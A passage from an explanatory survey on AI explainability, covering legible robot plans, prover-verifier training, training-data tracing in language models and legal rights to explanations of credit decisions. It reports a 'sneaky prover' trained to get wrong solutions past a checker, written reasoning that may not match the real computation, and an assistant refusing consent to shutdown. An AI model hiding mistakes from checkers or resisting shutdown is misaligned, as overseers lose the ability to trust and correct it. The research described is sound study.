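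Participants who asked for an explanation usually classified the plan correctly, whether they got all the differences, the smallest sufficient set, or an incomplete explanation that sometimes showed only that the plan would work. So people can understand corrections to a map and draw the right conclusion from them. It is unclear how much the explanations improved their judgement, because the analysis has no comparison group that judged the same plans without explanations. A map is also unusually easy to correct, so an explanation about the robot's abilities, such as the need to tuck in its arm before driving, might be harder to follow.

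Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was optimal on their own map, as the theory predicts, but they still did so about a third of the time. When the plan looked worse than necessary on their map and should have puzzled them, they asked only about 60% of the time. The threat of losing 400 points probably made some people cautious, and others may not have noticed a shorter route, as the theory's perfect planners would. The 2018 version of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* reports that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked much more often than the other, so a robot that explains the same amount to everyone would suit few of them.

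Chakraborti and colleagues used the same game to compare how much each kind of plan requires of the robot. A balanced plan partly meets the commander's expectations and comes with a shorter explanation.

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's optimal plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 |

Acting as expected nearly tripled the plan cost here. If one unit of plan cost counts as much as one correction, the optimal plan has a total penalty of 2.5, the balanced plan 4 and the explicable plan 10.5. On these averages, the explicable plan is best only when a unit of plan cost counts for less than about 0.13 of a correction. This threshold is rough because the averages come from different maps. Balanced plans had no visible advantage for the commander, because they still looked too long on the old map and people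 asked about them as often as about the optimal ones. The paper counts 382 cases that required explanations, which is puzzling because 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen only 324 plans.

After the game, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased, but this came from a single question, and the researchers hadn't measured trust before the game. If people had come to trust the robot more, they might have asked for fewer explanations as the game went on, but the researchers saw no clear trend. The robot also never proposed an impossible plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have stopped trusting it when they should have.

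### Solutions written for a weaker checker

A language model can also write out its steps for someone to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. They call such solutions legible, a different sense of the word from revealing a goal early. In their experiments, a strong model solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether the solutions were correct.

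The training had several rounds. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The strong model, called the prover, then learned to play two parts. It earned a reward when the verifier accepted a correct solution from the "helpful" prover or a wrong one from the "sneaky" prover. The next verifier also trained on these solutions, so it became harder to fool.

The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. Training the model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking them as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model. With the new method, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, even though only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. However, the new method improved the model's own accuracy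 only about half as much as training for correct answers alone.

This resembles explicable planning, where the robot also accepts a worse plan so that an observer can follow it. But here the researchers could compare people's judgements with a known solution, which makes the result more informative than a rating. The method is limited because the verifier needs training problems with known answers. The problems were also short, and the result may not hold for solutions that take hours to check.

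People became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as the same training went on. So a model that learns to write for a checker can also learn to hide mistakes from one, much as a planner that predicts what an observer will infer can be used to deceive that observer.

### Why a plan people can follow may not be the real reasoning

In this kind of training, the reward depends on the written solution and on whether its answer is correct. Nothing compares the text with the computation that produced the answer. The model might recognise a familiar type of problem, arrive at the answer directly, and then write steps that a checker scores highly. The mismatch is clear in the sneaky prover, which is rewarded for a wrong answer that looks right and doesn't mention that aim in its solution.

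This may not matter for a mathematics problem, because if every step is valid, the answer is right however the model found it. But a language model could refuse the bank's applicant a loan because of her postcode and then write an orderly argument about her debts. A loan officer could check every statement in that argument, find them all true, and still not discover that the postcode decided the case. The officer would learn more by changing the postcode and running the model again.

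A robot's plan is closer to what produces its behavior, because the robot carries out the plan's steps. But the steps don't show why the planner chose that plan over others. The legible reach for a cup bends to the side because the planner has calculated what an observer will think. Some people who watched the reach noticed this, while others thought it was just the efficient way to get to the cup.

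## What tracing has found in existing language models

Researchers who don't trust a language model's written argument can look at the texts it learned from. For a given answer from a finished model, they score or search the training data and read the top-ranked texts. They usually can't afford to retrain the model to check the result, so these texts only suggest where the answer came from. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the large studies of this kind did not check whether the top-ranked texts have the property that matters. A text can score high because of something else that often occurs with that property.

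Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the training data for a single answer takes about as much computation as training the model. Most studies therefore score only a sample of the data and process dozens of answers in one pass.

### Larger models and more abstract matches

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than about 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. For most answers, they scored at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

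In one example, someone asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused, saying it would like to go on existing and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences had little in common with this reply beyond shared phrases. One was about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a crew has to leave the ship's computer, Hal, behind. Another top sequence described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

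Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains how to interpret such a difference. If a model answered by splicing together passages it had seen, the top sequences should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. Sequences that share only a theme with the answer suggest that the model has learned more general concepts. The researchers also translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, and found that the top ten English sequences influenced the translations considerably more in the larger models.

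The influence was spread over many texts, so an answer usually can't be traced to just one. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. But scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence would raise the answer's probability by only about a tenth.

The models were surprisingly sensitive to word order. A training text had a noticeable influence only if the words related to the question came before those related to the answer. Suppose a model completes "The first president of the United States was" with "George Washington". A training text that mentions the office before the name could influence this answer, but one that mentions Washington first would have almost no influence.

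Some of these patterns may come from the method. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response, not against retraining. They also generally left out of their examples sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. The published examples may therefore look more sensible than the raw rankings, and the researchers don't know whether the sequences they left out were errors or real influences. They traced only the first stage of training, before fine-tuning, in models smaller than the assistant that gave the replies, so the shutdown example may show how such a reply became possible but doesn't explain why the assistant gave it.

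### Reasoning and factual questions

Ruis and colleagues used the same technique to test whether models retrieve the answers to mathematics problems or work them out. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

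A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence other slope problems similarly, although the problems used different numbers. Factual questions mostly didn't show this pattern, and each one depended on its own set of documents. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones.

The researchers then looked for the answers themselves in the 500 documents that ranked highest for each question, which is the top 0.01%.

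| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 2 questions | none |
| Slope problems with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

When the researchers searched part of the sample, they found solution steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in documents ranked outside the top 500, so the reasoning answers were not altogether missing from the sample. High-ranking documents often showed how to solve such problems, for example with a few lines of code that compute a slope. Texts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common near the top as expected by chance.

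The 55% and 30% are not success rates for the tracing method. The researchers chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and a document with the right answer may not have contributed to a model's wrong answer. For other questions, the sample may have contained no document with the answer. The researchers also asked the larger model about more obscure facts, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and they think this explains its lower figure.

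Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers, though they describe their results as "evidence, and not proof". They think it unlikely that the models instead rely on rare documents missing from the sample, partly because the pattern mostly disappeared for questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. In a separate test, they removed high-scoring examples from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples. This supports the scores in general, but it doesn't test the documents behind these particular findings.

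### Stating a fact and teaching it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, scored the whole training set to avoid missing documents. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 365 million passages of web text. They compared TrackStar with keyword search and with Gecko, a program that finds texts with similar meanings, on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in.

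The researchers first checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. Then they measured each passage's tail-patch score, which is the change in the right answer's probability after one more training step on that passage.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
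| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Plain gradient similarity | 1.5% | +0.04% |

Keyword search was much better at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect on the model. Measuring the effect on the model probably favours gradient methods, but the gap isn't due to keyword search picking the wrong passages. In another test, Wikipedia sentences already labelled as stating the facts raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar picked.

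One reason is that texts the model already predicts confidently get low influence scores, so a passage that taught the model early in training that Munich is in Germany may still rank low.

A model can also reach the right answer without having learned the fact. The model in this experiment correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have guessed from the first name. For the native language of a man called van Sheltema, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other results were noise. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded advertised a podcast about comics.

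Tracing also helped check answers that were marked wrong. For 1,592 of the facts, the model's answer didn't match the answer key, but in 28.5% of these cases at least one of the top ten passages supported it. Many of these supported answers were correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key said "comedian".

Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer. They suggest that better models rely more on passages that contain the facts.

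Keyword search sometimes finds more influential texts than TrackStar does. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) traced whole sentences written by a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. One more training step on the top ten texts from keyword search changed a sentence's probability by 57% on average, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random texts. They ran TrackStar without one of its corrections and counted rises and falls in probability alike, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. But the results suggest that TrackStar's advantage depends on the model and on what people trace.

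### Verbatim matches in OLMoTrace

Influence scores take too much computation for a training set of several trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for wording in the training data that is identical to wording in the model's answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. It searches all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

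This is possible because the researchers prepare an index in advance. The index works like a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow each position. To find the longest match for a phrase, the program looks up where the phrase would belong in the list and compares it with the entries just before and after. It repeats this from every token of the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the matches with the most words or the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and sorts them by how many words they share with the whole conversation.

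When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool found the words "I'm going on an adventure" in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase there or from other texts, or put the words together itself. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer or supports its claims.

The search for matches doesn't use the model, so the tool would have returned the same documents if a person had typed the same conversation. But an influence score depends on the model's parameters, and it can be high for a text that shares almost no wording with the answer, such as the desert scene.

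Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on pieces of seven tokens but often missed the source of pieces longer than 15 tokens, because each new name breaks a match.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on a model's moral judgements. Of the text that matched the training data, 86% was in the model's written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision is much shorter than the reasoning, so it has fewer words to match, but the low share could also suggest that the model doesn't copy its decisions.

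### Tracing unwanted behaviour

Researchers can test their findings when the training stage is short enough to repeat. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a version of OLMo 2 that complied with dangerous requests in some contexts. They looked for the cause in its preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. They ranked the pairs by how closely the change in the network's internal activations resembled the change that accompanied the unwanted behaviour.

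Retraining without the top-ranked pairs, which nobody had planted for the experiment, reduced the behaviour by 63%. This is good evidence that those pairs caused much of it. Switching their labels, so that the other answer counted as better, reduced the behaviour by 78%. This result is weaker evidence about the original cause, because the switched pairs also train the model against the behaviour.

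*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a simple formula that predicts a behaviour from features inside the network, then estimates how each fine-tuning example shifts the formula. Some examples had their largest effect on features they were not meant to change, so removing an example to correct one behaviour could alter another.

In another case from 2026, the cause was not a document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a setting that changes its style, produced 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin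 mentions as other responses.

OpenAI found that a reward signal used to train this personality accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes. A ranking of training texts might have identified answers that mentioned goblins often, but not the reward signal that encouraged them. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made all three changes, a later fall in goblin mentions would not show which change worked.

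### When the training data are secret

People outside OpenAI noticed something odd before the company explained it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI had published its coding agent's instructions, which twice told the model not to talk about goblins unless they were clearly relevant. Readers could guess that something had gone wrong in training, but they could not find the reward signal.

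Many companies publish a model's parameters but not its training data, and others publish neither. An outsider who has only the parameters can compute the gradient for any text she has, but she can't tell whether the model trained on it or which other texts would have scored higher. If she doesn't have the parameters either, she can't compute gradients at all. If the bank bought a language model from such a company, it could still change an applicant's postcode and run the model again, or fit a local surrogate, but it couldn't trace a refusal to the training texts that contributed to it.

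Independent researchers therefore often work on the few models with public training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), for example, mainly studied OLMo models because their data is public. Findings from such models may not hold for larger models with private data, since influence patterns in Anthropic's study changed so much with model size. Other researchers can't repeat the Anthropic and Cohere rankings because both studies used private training data, although Ruis and colleagues released some of the documents they found.

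A company could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own data and show users the matches without publishing the rest. But Liu and colleagues caution that such a tool makes copyrighted, personal or toxic text in the data easier to find, which gives companies a reason not to offer one.

If a company reports what it found in its own data, outsiders may be unable to check the claim. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the tracing method that supports the claim they want to make about which data mattered, even if other methods gave different results. If the data and parameters were public, a critic could run the other methods and compare the results.

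## How explanations are used in lending, medicine and law

Companies that can compute an explanation often don't show it to the person affected. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that the main users of explanations were the engineers who build the models. The engineers used them to find faults before a model went into service.

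### Who sees the explanations

About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods. They hoped explanations would help them find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, pass the internal audits that financial firms require, and answer customers' complaints. The other thirty or so described methods their organisations had tried or adopted. The paper lists eight examples of deployed explanations, six of which use feature weights. Engineers used five of the eight, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators used the other three. None was meant for the people affected by the decision.

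One company in the study helps lenders explain their credit models. It computes Shapley values, and the lender's risk analysts use them to check whether the model relies on the features a human would use. Support staff can also use the values to answer a customer's questions, giving a percentage for each feature, such as 55% for age in the paper's example. The company doesn't show the explanations to applicants but hopes to eventually.

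Such percentages don't show how much the features moved the score in total. Age gets 55% whether it moved the score by 0.011 out of a total of 0.02 or by 0.33 out of 0.6.

The organisations' checks on their explanations were also weak. For the loan and insurance models, they checked completeness. Shapley values are complete by construction, so this check can catch a calculation error but not a badly chosen baseline. Many organisations also judged explanations by whether experts agreed with them, and the credit company complained that LIME's explanations went against human intuition. But experts can find an explanation convincing even when it isn't faithful to the model. If the model relies on a feature that no loan officer would consider, a faithful explanation should look wrong to a loan officer.

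Such surprises can be useful to engineers. A team at another organisation trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers, and heat maps showed that it was relying on the mouth. People who raise their cheeks are often smiling, so the model had learned the wrong cue.

Interviews like these record what people say their organisations do and which obstacles they remember, so they can't establish how common a practice is or whether it led to better decisions. Most of the organisations that described their methods belonged to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most companies. One scientist said that executives had pushed for explainability, sometimes only as a box to tick. The interviews also took place before large language models came into wide use. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*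 (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop where academics, companies, lawyers and policymakers tried to agree on a shared language for explanations.

### How data scientists read the charts

If engineers are the main users of explanations, it matters whether they understand them. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers had planted six common problems in the data or the task. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

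Five participants used SHAP charts. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the model itself. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four voiced any suspicion about the ages. One of the others saw the jump at 38, didn't know the reason, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it.

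Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. When asked what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant, 5.6% gave an accurate description and 16.4% a partly accurate one. More than half did not understand it at all, and people who misunderstood the charts often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model ready.

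The additive model's charts were easier to read than SHAP's, which fits Rudin's preference for readable models. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

These results also show that self-reports are only partly reliable. In the survey, people's confidence in understanding the charts had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy in reading them, so they had some idea of how well they understood. But a data scientist who tells an interviewer that SHAP helped her check a model may have overlooked most of its faults. The participants worked with an unfamiliar model for a short time, and they might have found more faults when working with their own data.

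### Turning feature weights into reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular*, these must be the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

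The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied this rule to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Under the circular, a lender whose algorithm is too complex for it to identify specific reasons accurately must still give them, and therefore breaks the law by using such an algorithm. Lawyers complained in a JD Supra commentary, *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements*, that the circular gave lenders no guidance on how to comply.

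The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed the regulator's published interpretation but not the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

A bank that uses feature weights to explain a refusal computes them for the applicant, keeps the ones that lowered her score, ranks them by size, and translates the largest few into ordinary language. Each later step can go wrong even if the bank computes the weights correctly.

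The first difficulty is the comparison. Suppose the bank's model adds one point for every 1,000 of income and subtracts ten for each missed payment, and the applicant has an income of 40,000 and one missed payment.

| Compared with | Average income | Average missed payments | Weight of her income | Weight of her missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 38,000 | 0.6 | +2 | −4 |
| Approved applicants | 55,000 | 0.2 | −15 | −8 |

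In the first comparison, her missed payment is the only reason for the refusal, and her income helped her. In the second, her income is the main reason. Both comparisons describe the same model correctly, so a bank could choose the one that gives the less embarrassing reason. The second seems closer to what she wants to know, because it compares her with people who got the loan.

Ranking the reasons for a decision can also hide an important one. If three overlapping columns record an applicant's debts and each lowers her score by 5 points, a missed payment that lowers it by 8 ranks first, even though her debts lower it by 15 in total. Kaur and colleagues deliberately added a similar duplication to their data, and only three of their 11 participants noticed it.

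Translating feature weights into reasons for an applicant adds another guess. LIME might give a negative weight to "income between 30,000 and 40,000", and the bank might report this as "insufficient income". The applicant would conclude that earning more would help, but a feature weight can't guarantee that. The bank should query the model with a higher income before giving this reason.

### A refused phone contract

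In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian woman, known as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

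The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough. The agency provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation. CK went to court again. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule.

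The Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. In a case like CK's, the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

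The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's law was too restrictive because it normally denied access when a trade secret was involved.

The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so it would affect influence tracing. A list of the past loans that pushed the model towards refusal contains information about other borrowers. The bank could give the list to an authority or a court but might not be able to show it to the applicant.

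### Article 86 and its starting date

*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, when the person affected believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, whoever uses the system, here the bank, must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision.

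These high-risk systems are the ones listed in the Act's Annex III, except for one category. Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, points out that they include systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

The start date of this right is less clear. The EU AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, the main rules for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes to the Act, none to Article 86, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes that the Omnibus postpones only individual obligations and certain categories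 of system.

An applicant could therefore argue that she has had the right under Article 86 since August 2026. But Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is among the postponed rules. A bank could reply that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply. The wording allows both arguments, and a court may have to decide between them. Until then, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

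### Would a LIME or SHAP output be enough?

None of these rules prescribes a method, so the answer depends on what each one requires.

| Legal duty | What the applicant must learn | What a list of feature weights leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The specific, principal reasons for the refusal | Whether the largest weights are the real reasons |
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | How the score was produced, and what would have changed it |
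| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Who made the decision, and how much the score counted |

The list fits the American duty best, since the law requires a few specific reasons. But the list would have to be accurate, and LIME can produce different reasons when the bank runs it twice.

A list of weights alone would probably not satisfy the GDPR. Dun & Bradstreet had in effect given CK such a list, with all the weights equal, and it did not explain the result. The Court's suggestion about different personal data is closer to querying the model directly. The bank could tell the applicant that her application would have succeeded without the missed payment, but that an extra 5,000 of income would not have been enough. It can check both statements by running the model, and she can understand them without knowing what a Shapley value is. The bank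 should also briefly explain which data it used and how the score led to the refusal.

Article 86 also requires facts that no analysis of the model can provide. The bank would have to say whether a loan officer reviewed the case and whether she could have overruled the score.

### Medicine: explanations or validated accuracy

One organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted to flag errors in applications to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, and explain how to correct them. Its program searched for the smallest change to an application that would alter the model's output. Some changes are impossible in practice, so the program used the training data to guide the search and let experts rule out specific changes. This use is administrative, and the people who fill in the form can check the suggested correction themselves.

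A doctor may not be able to tell whether an explanation of an AI system's diagnosis is right. Some people therefore argue that hospitals should rely on validated accuracy, which is how often the system has been right when tested on patients like theirs. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help.

The opposing argument is that accuracy is an average over the patients in the test, so a doctor can't use it to identify which of today's cases the system has got wrong. It also may not hold at another hospital. The model that relied on patients' identification numbers, for example, would have done well on test data from the same source as its training data.

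Explanations improved performance in fewer than half of the medical studies mentioned earlier, so they can't replace a test of the system's accuracy. Even Hatherley and colleagues, who defend explanations, would combine them with such tests. Explanations are probably most reliably useful during development, when developers can use them to find a fault, such as reliance on the identification number, and then confirm it with new data.

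Patients may also have a weaker legal claim to an explanation than borrowers. The law firm Reed Smith notes that AI in medical devices falls under Annex I of the AI Act and must comply by 2 August 2028. Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, so it doesn't apply to a diagnostic program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### Tracing and planning in routine use

More than half of the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study preferred influence functions for finding the training examples behind a prediction, but only one had deployed them.

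One insurer wanted to explain premiums to drivers by showing them how it had priced similar drivers in the past. The calculation, which used the Hessian, took too long to give customers an answer. When it did finish, many of the top results were unusual drivers who had a large influence on everyone's premium but resembled nobody. A simple search for similar drivers would have worked better.

This evidence comes from a few organisations in 2019, and methods that need less computation have appeared since. The large tracing studies at Anthropic and Cohere were research projects, not services for customers. OLMoTrace is fast enough for everyday use but doesn't measure influence.

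The interviews were about predictive models, so they provide no evidence on explicable planning. The evidence for explicable and legible plans described earlier comes from simulations, videos and short laboratory tasks. It doesn't establish whether any company routinely uses such planners, or how office workers would respond after months of sharing a corridor with a robot that uses one.
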